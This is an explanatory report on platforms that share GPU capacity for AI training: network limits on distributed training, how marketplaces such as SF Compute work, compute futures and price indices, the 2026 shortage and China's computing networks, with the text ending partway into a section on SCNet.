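# Compute-sharing platforms for AI training: do they pool hardware or match users to capacity?

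## What are compute-sharing platforms, and what does training need from them?

A compute-sharing platform gathers computing hardware from many owners and offers it to people who don't have enough. For AI, the scarce hardware is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). People want these chips to train models or to run trained ones.

Who sets up such a platform, and why, varies a good deal. Marketplaces do it for money. Salad, for example, rents out gaming PCs while their owners are not using them, which by Salad's count is 22 hours a day on average, and over one 30-day sample its machines stood in 156 countries. In a government network, a state or a group of states funds or brokers access to large machines, mostly for researchers and smaller companies. Contributed-hardware projects ask people to lend machines to a common task. Folding@home has simulated proteins this way on volunteers'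 computers, and newer projects train language models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, report on a run that the company Pluralis Research opened to the public, in which 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

Whether a platform's hardware works together on one large model depends on how much data the chips have to exchange during training and how fast the links between them are, not on who owns the hardware.

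### Chips, servers and clusters

Manufacturers rate AI chips in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, the number of additions and multiplications a chip can do each second. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision for its H100, the usual reference point, but that speed is possible only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Otherwise it runs at about half that speed, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, which is one PFLOPS. A thousand PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. Newer chips are faster, so analysts often convert a mix of chips into "H100-equivalents". NVIDIA's Rubin chip, in full production in 2026, runs at 4 PFLOPS at the same precision, so it counts as about four.

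FLOP without the "per second" counts operations and measures the size of a training run. One H100 running at full speed for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. When a platform quotes a large number of FLOP/s, that is the total speed of its hardware, not the size of any model trained on it.

Chips typically come eight to a server. In NVIDIA's DGX B300, a proprietary connection called NVLink joins the eight GPUs, and eight ports of 800 gigabits per second connect the server to others. In the Rubin generation, NVLink joins all 72 chips in a rack. A cluster is many such servers or racks at one site, joined by a fast dedicated network so that they can work as one machine. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on a cluster of 16,384 H100s.

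### One training step

Training a language model means repeating the same procedure many thousands of times. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide it into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass then calculates, for each weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved a little. These numbers make up the gradient, which has one entry per weight and so is about as large as the model itself. Because a batch is usually too big for a chip's memory, the chip runs both passes on smaller portions and adds up their gradients, which is the third phase. Once every portion is done, the weight update adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and the procedure repeats with the new weights.

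A typical batch for a large model holds one to ten million tokens, too many for one chip to process in a reasonable time. Avesani and colleagues ran a GPT-2-type model with about 128 million parameters on a single GPU and measured 105,000 tokens per second, enough to process three billion tokens in eight hours. By their rough scaling, training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take more than three years. Memory is an even tighter limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, but a model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and training needs another four to ten times that amount for gradients and other working data.

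So engineers divide the work, and they have three main ways of doing it.

With data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data. Before each weight update, the copies average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, so they all make the same change and stay identical. This happens once per step, but the data involved is as large as the model, which is 256 megabytes for the small GPT-2 model.

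Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among machines. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and gradients return in the opposite direction, so only neighbours exchange data. In the same worked example, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary between machines in each direction for every portion of the batch.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer, so the chips must combine partial results several times per layer. Avesani and colleagues put this at one 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. That is impractical over a slow link, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack and use the other two methods between servers. *CrossPipe* (2025), a study of training across data centres, rules out tensor parallelism between sites that are far apart.

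### How fast the links are

A model with one billion parameters has a gradient of 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) calculates that sending it takes at least 16 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second, which the company took as typical between data centres. The table below repeats the calculation for other links, using NVIDIA's specifications for the fast ones. The slower ones are the median download speed that Avraham and colleagues recorded among Pluralis's contributors and the typical home upload speed given in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI.

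| Link | Speed | Time to send 2 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server (H100, NVLink) | 900 gigabytes per second | a few milliseconds |
| Between servers in a cluster (one port) | 800 gigabits per second | 0.02 seconds |
| Between data centres (Prime Intellect's example) | 1 gigabit per second | 16 seconds |
| Internet, median Pluralis contributor (download) | 703 megabits per second | 23 seconds |
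| Internet, typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | about 4.5 minutes |

These are best cases, because in the most common form of all-reduce each of *p* participants sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the gradient, which is close to double its size when there are more than a few participants. The row for data centres also doesn't show how widely speeds vary. Prime Intellect gave a range from 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second.

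How much a slow connection holds up training depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the computation. At the measured speed, eight chips training the small GPT-2 model would finish the computation for a step of about 524,000 tokens in roughly 0.6 seconds. If the chips were in eight homes with 60-megabit uploads, the all-reduce that follows would take about a minute, leaving them idle 99 per cent of the time. That model is tiny by current standards. For one with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI calculated that each exchange over such a link would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years. Nobody would train that way, and some methods cut the traffic enormously, but they have to close this gap and they depart from ordinary training to do it.

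Delay adds to the problem. According to Avraham and colleagues, a signal crosses a data-centre network in a few microseconds, while a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Training can more or less tolerate the internet delay if machines exchange data once per step, but not if they do so several times in every layer.

Stragglers are also a problem, because a step in ordinary training is not over until every participant has finished it, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the rest. The Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, even in a purpose-built cluster with staff and spare parts. Machines whose owners can switch them off at any moment are much less reliable. Better chips do not solve the problem and may even increase the waste. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements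 in which the share of time that chips spent on useful work fell fastest for powerful ones such as the H100 as the number of machines grew.

### Work that tolerates slow links

All of this applies most strongly to pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Each step starts from weights that depend on everything the chips did in the step before, so the chips have to keep exchanging data for weeks or months.

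Running a finished model, known as inference, differs from training because one user's request does not depend on another's. A provider can put copies of the model in many places and send each request to whichever is free. Amazon's Bedrock service routes requests among its cloud regions in this way, and Cloudflare runs models on GPUs spread over its worldwide network, as *HACO* (2026) describes. But if a model is too big for a single chip, the chips that hold each copy have to exchange data constantly for every request, as *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) stresses. Spreading whole copies across locations therefore works better than splitting one copy between them.

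Small fine-tuning jobs can also be spread across separate machines. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a modest amount of extra data. A popular variant, LoRA, trains only a small set of additional weights and can often fit on one consumer GPU. The image-generation site Civitai, quoted in Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, serves images from more than 600 consumer GPUs and trains over 15,000 LoRAs a month. These are separate jobs, so their number is not evidence that Salad's machines could train one large model together.

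Many scientific computations can be split into small jobs that don't have to finish together. A group testing a million candidate molecules, for example, can send them out in small batches and collect the results whenever they come back. Computer scientists call this high-throughput computing. *High-Throughput Computing (HTC) and its Requirements*, from the makers of HTCondor, a widely used program for managing such work, explains that its users care about operations per month or year rather than per second. Salad's documentation recommends its network for similar queues of jobs, including transcription and molecular simulation. It also warns that only some of the network's machines can upload large amounts of data quickly, which ordinary pretraining would need all of them to do.

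Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, falls in between. Many machines can generate the attempts separately while a smaller group updates the weights.

### Matching and pooling

Suppose ten owners each have a cluster of 1,000 H100s, and a platform lists all ten clusters. The platform can assign each cluster to a different user. Each user then trains a separate model at a peak speed of 1 EFLOPS, and no data needs to pass between the sites during training. This is matching, in which the platform assigns a user capacity inside one existing cluster.

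The platform can instead put all ten clusters to work on one model. In pooling, clusters or machines at different sites work on one training job at the same time, so the sites have to communicate throughout the run. If they could do so without slowing training, the single user would have 10 EFLOPS and could train a model with about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the 8.6 × 10^24 available to each of the ten separate users (real runs reach only a fraction of these peak figures). The ten separate users cannot get the same result by adding their models together at the end, because the models diverge from the first step.

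The aggregate capacity, meaning the sum of what the platform lists, monitors or can schedule, is 10,000 chips under both matching and pooling. The difference is in the largest single job, which is 1,000 chips under matching and 10,000 under pooling. So the test for every platform here is how much capacity it has used in one training run, and whether that run spanned several sites or owners.

Whether a training run pools hardware across sites is a separate question from whether it pools hardware across owners. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned all the hardware. A run like Pluralis's uses hardware from multiple sites and multiple owners. A marketplace may list hardware from thousands of owners while its biggest customer rents a single cluster from one of them.

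The test also doesn't sort organisations neatly, because the same one can both pool hardware and match users to capacity. In 2024 Prime Intellect was gathering GPUs from around the world for researchers to use and announcing plans to train large models across several clusters at once. It later pooled contributors' machines to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that the company returned to a centralised setting for the larger INTELLECT-3, which involved fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

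## How do commercial marketplaces match buyers with GPUs?

A commercial marketplace connects companies that have hardware with companies that will pay to use it. Someone also has to set the price, check the quality and take responsibility when a machine breaks. San Francisco Compute, or SF Compute, publishes its procedure in unusual detail, so a single order there can show how the business works. SF Compute says it started as an AI lab that had bought too large a cluster and had to sublet it or go out of business. It now rents out other companies' clusters as well as ones it builds and runs for investors.

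### One order on SF Compute

SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* specifies that hardware owners must provide servers with eight H100s or newer NVIDIA chips and a dedicated network of at least 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, or 3,200 for each server. All the servers must be able to send at full speed at once. The internet connection can be much slower: for a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the required minimum works out to 1 gigabit per second per server, about 1/3,200 of the capacity of the internal network. Two such clusters could exchange files easily enough, but they aren't designed to train a model together.

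SF Compute then tests the cluster rather than relying on the owner's word. Each server runs under heavy load for 16 to 24 hours, then the whole cluster runs for one to five days, usually two. The standard cluster-wide test repeats the all-reduce operations that data-parallel training relies on. A single dropped network link fails the test, and the owner has to fix the fault before SF Compute repeats that stage.

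Once accepted, an owner gives SF Compute most of the control over the hardware. SF Compute installs its own operating system, restarts machines remotely and manages the network partitions that keep one customer out of another's memory. The owner must still keep technicians on site around the clock. The two sides also sign a contract that guarantees a level of service, and SF Compute promises in *Instance types* to pass that guarantee on to the buyer.

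SF Compute's *SKUs* explains that every combination of chip, network, machine shape and zone is a separate product with its own order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. Each order is filled from a single book, and because a zone is one physical data centre, all the servers in an order are at the same site. A customer can hold time at several sites in one account, which SF Compute confusingly calls a "pool", but the account only records who owns which hours and doesn't connect the machines.

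Suppose a start-up wants 16 servers, or 128 H100s, for 30 days, and will pay up to $36 per server-hour, or $4.50 per GPU-hour. The prices are invented, but the rules are SF Compute's. The order covers 11,520 server-hours, so the platform sets aside $414,720 of the start-up's credit. If someone is already offering suitable time at $32 per server-hour, the start-up pays that price, because the order placed first sets the price. The bill is $368,640, and the platform returns the other $46,080. If nothing suitable is on offer, SF Compute cancels the order unless the buyer has chosen to keep it open. By default, a purchase also fills completely or not at all, which matters for training because half the servers may not have enough memory for the model.

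SF Compute charges sellers a fixed amount per server-hour plus a percentage of the sale, and it can set different rates for different customers. Buyers pay no fee.

The form of access the start-up picks determines what it receives. SF Compute offers virtual machines, bare metal (physical servers with no software layer in between), and clusters that it manages with Slurm or Kubernetes, two programs for distributing jobs among servers. In August 2026 the bare-metal and Slurm options came with InfiniBand, the fast network between servers, but virtual machines did not yet have it. A buyer of virtual machines could therefore get 16 servers in one building and still be unable to use them as a cluster for training a large model.

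Servers also fail, and *Instance types*, part of the older documentation, says customers should expect this. SF Compute tries to replace a failed server with a working one. If it can't, it refunds the buyer, who can spend the refund on another server at the current price.

If the start-up's plans change, it can sell its remaining time on the same order book. In SF Compute's guide to reselling, a company with five servers needs only two over a three-day holiday, so it offers the other three, a total of 216 server-hours. Anything running on a server stops when its time is sold. Other customers can buy as little as one server for one minute, so resale tends to split large blocks of capacity into smaller ones. SF Compute says customers recovered an average of 25 per cent of their spending this way in September 2026. For a customer who recovered that share, a price of $4.50 per GPU-hour would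 fall to about $3.38.

SF Compute's *Supercomputers you can sublease* advertises contracts from one server for one hour to thousands of servers for several years. Two thousand servers would hold 16,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, but customers negotiate deployments on that scale with SF Compute's staff, who can arrange a custom cluster. The network design in *Cluster Requirements*, which scales toward about 2,048 GPUs, is probably a better guide to how large an order can be when it uses capacity that suppliers bring to the market.

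### Listings, auctions and introductions

SF Compute stands between owner and user throughout the rental. Other marketplaces do less. Compute Exchange, for instance, lists GPUs by location, rental period, price and availability (Hindustan Times, *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*). In July 2026 it opened a market for used H100s and for A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, where buyers receive the physical chips and have to find somewhere to run them. Gillin (2026) reported in September that it had added a GPU inventory manager (*Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases*).

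Fluence runs auctions. According to its August 2026 announcement, carried by Fortune (2026), it offers reserved clusters with fixed dates, terms and capacity, as well as GPUs that customers can rent immediately. Buyers bid against each other for a cluster when chips are scarce, and providers can cut their prices to fill it when chips are plentiful.

Akash uses a reverse auction. The customer posts a description of the machine it needs and the most it will pay, providers bid for the job, and the customer accepts one of the bids. The work then runs on that provider's hardware.

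Prime Intellect's marketplace gathers the offers of many clouds in one place, so that a customer can compare them and rent from one.

Vast.ai and Salad offer machines from much smaller owners. On Vast.ai, owners set their own prices, and customers who can tolerate interruptions can bid for cheaper time, but they lose the machine if someone bids more. Salad's customers supply a packaged program, and Salad runs copies of it on whichever gaming PCs are free. Customers on both platforms can rent many machines at once, but these are often in different places and connected over the ordinary internet, so they don't form a cluster.

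NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, has both rented out GPUs and run a marketplace for them. In 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, renting GPUs from companies such as CoreWeave and subletting them to its own customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud* reports that the company later moved most of that capacity to internal research and shifted its work with outside customers to DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace announced in May 2025. On Lepton, developers buy capacity from participating clouds or connect machines they already have, and manage both through one interface. NVIDIA doesn't rent out GPUs itself on Lepton, but it benefits because the marketplace keeps smaller clouds tied to its chips and software.

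Lepton, which NVIDIA's product page calls a "virtual global AI factory", gives developers shared software for reaching different clouds, but it does not make those clouds work as one machine. According to NVIDIA's *Node Group*, a user starts a job by choosing a node group, a dedicated set of servers with one type of GPU, and the job runs on servers from that group. A team could use the same tools to train one model at a cloud in Europe and another at a cloud in Asia, but the documentation describes no way to train a single model across both node groups.

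Lepton's future is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort to make its own public* reports that NVIDIA moved its DGX Cloud business into its core engineering group and directed it toward internal work. NVIDIA's website still listed Lepton as a current product in September 2026.

NVIDIA also has a second marketplace, Compute MatchMake, which does even less than Lepton. A customer browses capacity by chip, region and date and sends a request. Neither side knows who the other is until a provider accepts, which is meant to make customers choose by technical specifications rather than connections. If the customer has asked several providers, the first to sign gets the deal. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* leave the price and contract entirely to the two parties, disclaim any guarantee that the capacity exists or suits the job, and mention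 no commission. Providers must be NVIDIA-certified cloud partners, and this requirement is Compute MatchMake's closest equivalent to the days of testing that SF Compute carries out.

### Why GPU time is hard to trade as a uniform good

Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, argued that computing power should become a tradable commodity like crude oil, which people can buy without knowing which well it came from. Salmon argued that this would attract investment, as oil futures and spectrum auctions had done. The difficulty is agreeing on a unit of computing power to trade.

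One hour on an H100 can differ from another in several ways, according to a list by Brett Harrison, who runs the derivatives exchange Architect, reported by Markets Media. The chip may be the SXM version, which sits on a board with fast links to other GPUs, or the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary slot. The customer may have reserved it or may lose it at any moment. The provider may be a giant cloud company (a "hyperscaler") or a smaller specialist (a "neocloud"), and the chip may be in America or Asia. The same chip can also vary greatly in performance and price between providers, partly because they wire and house their chips differently, according to the Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset*.

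Quantity and duration also affect what a GPU-hour is worth. In 2024 SF Compute's *How the market works* explained that the company had no single price per GPU-hour, and that a seller might charge a lower rate for 128 H100s for a month than for 16 for an hour. For training, it matters even more whether the GPUs are in one cluster. A thousand GPUs from ten sellers in ten cities cannot replace a cluster of a thousand, for the reasons given in section 1. A market that treated every H100-hour as equal would therefore misprice the clusters that people training large models want to buy.

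SF Compute splits the market into order books narrow enough that the goods within each are interchangeable, which leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each book. OneChronos instead wants to run a marketplace built around the differences between orders. Its founder, Kelly Littlepage, says compute "fails every measure of being a commodity", according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*.

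In 2014 a group of German technologists and financial-platform operators tried to standardise computing power. They launched the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, where companies could trade spare capacity on CPUs, the general-purpose chips that most cloud services then ran on, and hoped that futures and options would follow. The Hindustan Times reports that, according to the exchange's chief executive, Randolf Roth, they never did because CPUs were too difficult to standardise and connecting the different clouds cost too much. The venture closed in 2016.

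The newer marketplaces avoid the second problem. SF Compute replaces the owners' software with its own, so it has one system to run, while MatchMake leaves the integration to the customer. The first problem has become easier because a few NVIDIA models dominate the market, but also harder because training depends heavily on the network connecting the chips.

### Price indices and futures

Financial firms want to trade on the price of compute without delivering the compute itself. To do that, they need an index, which is a published figure for what a chip costs to rent. Two start-ups are competing to provide one.

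Silicon Data, founded in 2024 with backing from the trading firm DRW, combines completed deals with quoted prices, which makes its index smoother. Ornn counts only completed deals, so its index is harder to manipulate but more volatile. In June 2026 Silicon Data's price for an H100 was about 10 per cent above Ornn's, and two months earlier the gap had been 40 per cent. Gaps this large between two reputable indexes suggest that the market price is known only roughly.

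Neither start-up sees the contracts that the largest customers negotiate in private, as Semafor points out. Their indices rest on the more volatile prices of smaller clouds. Silicon Data also gets data from Compute Exchange, which the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026) describes as its sister company. Carmen Li is chief executive of both companies. Don Wilson, who founded DRW and co-founded Compute Exchange, says the index draws on many neoclouds and is hard to manipulate, but his role at Compute Exchange means he is not a neutral judge.

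CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges, plans futures on Silicon Data's prices for the H100 and its successor, the B200. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on Ornn's index. Each contract in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) represents 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month, and settles in cash. Buyers could choose any month up to three years ahead.

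A start-up that expects to rent 128 H100s in six months and fears a price rise could buy 128 futures contracts at $4 per GPU-hour. If the index is at $5 when the contracts end, the start-up receives $1 for each of 93,440 GPU-hours, and this $93,440 offsets the higher rent. If the index is at $3, the start-up loses $93,440 but pays less rent. The contracts don't provide GPUs in either case, so the start-up still has to find a cluster, and the futures won't help if none is available.

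The hedge is also imperfect when the start-up rents something other than what the index measures. CME's contracts would follow hourly on-demand prices at neoclouds, so they would only partly cover a company that rents H200s in one region on a one-year contract. Harrison replies that a hedge only has to be good enough to justify its cost. The oil market offers some support for his argument. In March 2026, futures in Oman and Dubai climbed above $150 a barrel while the American benchmark was below $100, and oil traders kept using both.

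Unlike oil, GPU-hours can't be stored. In most commodity markets, a trader can buy the good today, store it and deliver it later, which ties the futures price to today's price. According to a working paper described by Finance Magnates, this tie doesn't hold for compute, so its futures prices would instead reflect expected rents plus a risk premium.

CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, had to finish its review first. In August, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the regulator was asking for public comment. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar.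 Wilson called it a mistake to delay the launch with a lengthy comment period.

The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that CME would miss its date for compute futures. By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 comments, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Neither CME nor ICE had approval at the start of November, according to the newsletter Newcomer. It expected the comments to bear on whether compute is uniform and heavily traded enough to support a futures market.

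Some trading happens without the regulator's approval. Architect offers compute futures from Bermuda. Luxor, which used to serve mainly bitcoin miners, sells swaps to owners of GPU servers. The two sides agree on an hourly price. If the market price falls below it, Luxor pays the owner the difference, and if the market price rises above it, the owner pays Luxor. The Hindustan Times puts these contracts in the tens of millions of dollars, while Boston Consulting Group estimates that the world spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025.

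Semafor doubts that hyperscalers will ever join a compute futures market, because they benefit from prices that nobody else can see, and says that without real buyers and sellers of compute, such a market is just gambling. Li's best argument for the market is that it could make small firms safer borrowers by letting them lock in their rental income. Lenders currently charge these firms a lot because no one can measure the risk that rents will collapse. Safer borrowing could in time put more hardware on the marketplaces, though still one cluster at a time.

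### What the 2026 shortage changed

GPU rental prices rose steeply in 2026. In May Semafor reported that the hourly price of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had doubled since February, and that the H100 had gone up 63 per cent in a month on Ornn's index. Some of the H100 increase may be noise. The gap between Ornn's index and Silicon Data's shrank from 40 to 10 per cent that spring, so Silicon Data's price must have risen much less than Ornn's between April and June. Prices on longer contracts rose more slowly. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which found in the autumn that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60 per cent in a year.

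The available price figures are patchier. SF Compute's home page showed an average of $2.06 per GPU-hour in May. In the same month, bettors on Kalshi gave a 40 per cent chance that a B200 would cost at least $5.91 by the end of the week. These figures are for different chips and terms, so they aren't directly comparable.

The change in terms may have hurt small customers more than the change in price. Earlier in the boom, a start-up could rent a cluster from Amazon without a multiyear commitment. Cloud providers now ask for multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 per cent paid upfront, and sometimes for a guarantor. Start-ups therefore have to guess how much computing capacity they will need several years ahead. Leasing too much can bankrupt them, while leasing too little leaves them without capacity for new users.

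Many companies respond by booking more than they need, and some later resell the excess. The shortage has therefore given marketplaces both customers who want a few weeks of computing and leftover time from other customers to sell them. It has also led people to look for hardware in unusual places. SF Compute's chief technology officer, Eric Park, found one promising data centre in rural America in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

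Brokers do well in such conditions. Many work informally through WhatsApp and Telegram, and every business that needs computing power has what the Hindustan Times calls a "compute guy" who deals with them. Ornn now works as a broker as well as running its index, connecting data centres that have free capacity with start-ups that want short contracts. In the autumn, investors were discussing a valuation of around $1 billion for Ornn, though two other investors told Newcomer that they had passed on deals in the field, partly because the shortage might not last. SF Compute argues that customers would rather deal directly with whoever controls the cluster than with a chain of middlemen. It has an interest in that view, but the number of people between the user and the technician does matter when a server fails at night.

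Some venture-capital firms now act as brokers too. Radical Ventures has a small team that tracks free GPUs, compares contracts and introduces the start-ups it funds to providers. Its head, David Katz, says the team has negotiated deals worth billions of dollars over five years. Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, went further. In July 2026 it opened a cluster reserved for its own start-ups, after one of them could not find a contract for 120 GPUs that suited a two-month training run.

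The largest customers rarely use marketplaces. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power from SpaceX as part of a deal worth up to $45 billion. One of Anthropic's founders had visited Elon Musk's AI company to negotiate in person. Anthropic also asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided against providing it for now.

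## How do government networks share computing capacity?

Governments can give researchers and small companies access to AI chips by connecting existing machines, or by paying for machines and granting time on them. China is connecting data centres that belong to telecoms operators, cloud companies, research institutions and local governments. India subsidises time on private companies' GPUs, while the United States, Britain and the European Union rely mainly on supercomputers built with public money.

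### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's demand for computing is in the east, while much of its cheap electricity is in the west. In 2023 an executive at China Telecom's cloud company estimated that the largest cities accounted for about 70 per cent of national demand, according to SCMP's *China’s national computing power network accepts first provinces*. In 2022 four central government agencies launched East Data, West Computing, a programme to send data from the coast inland for processing and storage. It has eight hubs, five of them in western provinces. The western hubs concentrate on heavy work that can wait, as The Asymmetric's *Dawn of the supercomputing internet* explains. Officials use "clusters" to mean the ten groups of data centres within the hubs, and each data centre may hold several clusters of chips.

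Inner Mongolia is an example of why companies move computing work west. Green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, the climate cools the servers for nearly ten months of the year, and the network delay to Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). A national policy document cited in Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* also calls for sending suitable AI training and inference work west.

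The links between regions have improved quickly. Wang and Yang (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, report that the delay between any two hubs, and from any province to the hubs, is now under 20 milliseconds. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told them that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing cost perhaps more than a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. At full speed, such a line could carry the 2-gigabyte gradient from section 1 in about 0.16 seconds. But a Shanghai company that trains its model in Gansu sends its data there before the run and collects the model afterwards, so it doesn't need to exchange gradients between the two places.

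Many Chinese machines also stand idle. Xia Lixue, chief executive of the start-up Infinigence, told the same newspaper that the country's AI data centres use less than 60 per cent of their capacity on average, while other users can't get enough capacity. Fang said that, apart from companies building foundation models, most customers struggle to use more than 20 per cent of the GPU time they rent for a single purpose, like someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells computing by the amount used, but low use does explain why the government wants to share existing machines as well as build new ones.

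### Four networks with similar names

Press reports often treat China's separate efforts as one. A 2023 SCMP headline, for instance, used the name "national computing power network" for a different project from the one now known by almost the same name. In *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute close to the industry ministry, lists China Computing Net, the Supercomputing Internet, telecoms operators' platforms and local platforms as separate attempts. It says these have so far produced "local area networks" for particular sectors and regions.

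| Network | Who leads it | Who connects | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National integrated computing power network | National Data Administration | The eight hubs, some other data centres, and more than 20 organisations that schedule computing | A national view of capacity and a test platform for scheduling |
| China Computing Net (C2NET) | Pengcheng Laboratory | Data centres in several provinces | Access to linked centres, and research on the links |
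| China Computing Power Platform | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Provincial platforms and more than 200 service providers | A catalogue of computing products and AI models |
| National Supercomputing Internet (SCNet) | A consortium that the science ministry set up | More than 30 main computing centres | Computing time, software and AI tools |

China's national integrated computing power network is a nationwide plan rather than a single system. In April 2026 the country's leaders ranked it with the water, electricity, telecoms, pipeline and logistics networks as basic infrastructure. In October the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines for it, which Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes. The part people can see is a monitoring and scheduling test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute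 in Shenzhen. Its screens show how much AI computing capacity each region has, what it is being used for and how busy it is. In June they covered about 72 per cent of the national total.

People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) describes a network that sends data and tasks to places with free machines, rather than transmitting computing power as a grid transmits electricity. Software chooses the place based on how urgent the task is, which chips it needs and how much the user can pay. Zhang Xianghong, who works on the technical standards, compared this to a motorway where ambulances have their own lane. Remote surgery would use that lane, while the training of large models could wait in the ordinary lanes. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, said the goal was to match supply with demand.

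This is matching in the sense of section 1. The software handles whole tasks, and a training run is one task that waits for a suitable cluster. The explanation doesn't require two data centres to work on the same model. Zhang Huawei has built one of these systems, so his description deserves more weight than the usual slogans about turning the country into one giant computer.

Pengcheng Laboratory leads C2NET, an older network that the government unveiled in 2022. Data centres in Guangdong, Sichuan and Guizhou joined the following year. SCMP quoted the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, as predicting that computing would become a utility like electricity, which people could pay for wherever the supply was. A 2026 overview, *中国算力网*, defines C2NET as infrastructure for connecting different kinds of hardware at high speed and scheduling tasks across it. C2NET is easy to confuse with the National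 Data Administration's test platform, which the same laboratory hosts. C2NET also includes research, and Wang and Yang report that an expert panel has approved the laboratory's plans to demonstrate new long-distance fibre links.

MIIT's platform is closer to a shop, where by September 2026 more than 10,000 business users could choose from over 2,000 computing products and 300 large models, according to China Daily. MIIT is also building a separate hierarchy of exchanges to connect computing providers. Li (2026) reported that it has one national node, plus regional and industry nodes. Regional nodes register machines, arrange scheduling between providers and collect data. Each industry node brings together capacity for one sector, helps users choose from it, and connects to a regional node. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by the autumn.

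CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes how China Mobile connected its machines in Sichuan to a regional platform in three stages. First, it gave the machines standard identifiers and installed a gateway that reported to the platform how much capacity there was and how much was in use. Next, it marked the part that others could schedule and let the platform open and cancel cloud resources remotely. Finally, it added a Sichuan section to its online shop, with more than 20 configurations. Only just over ten customers, including a logistics company, had ordered by the time of the report.

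Shenzhen's city platform goes further, gathering more than 130 pools of machines across the country. For each order, it weighs chip type, location, network and cost. A start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to train a large model on machines in Guizhou, several hundred kilometres away. Shenzhen is short of chips, so finding capacity elsewhere is useful, but CAICT does not describe the Guizhou machines as working together with any in the city.

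Hubei's platform rents out cloud resources and servers, and it also accepts whole tasks. For example, a customer can submit a training job and choose whether the platform should favour low cost, speed, security, short network delays or green electricity. CAICT also lists training across sites with different types of chip among the platform's supported uses, which would be pooling. However, it names no model trained there in this way, and the results it gives for Hubei are mostly hoped-for benefits to the local economy.

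### How SCNet works

SCNet grew out of CNGrid, a research network that China's science ministry began building around 2000. In April 2023 the ministry founded a consortium of supercomputing centres, laboratories and universities under Qian Depei, the computer scientist behind much of CNGrid, and SCNet opened a year later. The consortium's report from the month of the launch, quoted by The Asymmetric, describes the core idea as connecting many suppliers through an e-commerce platform.

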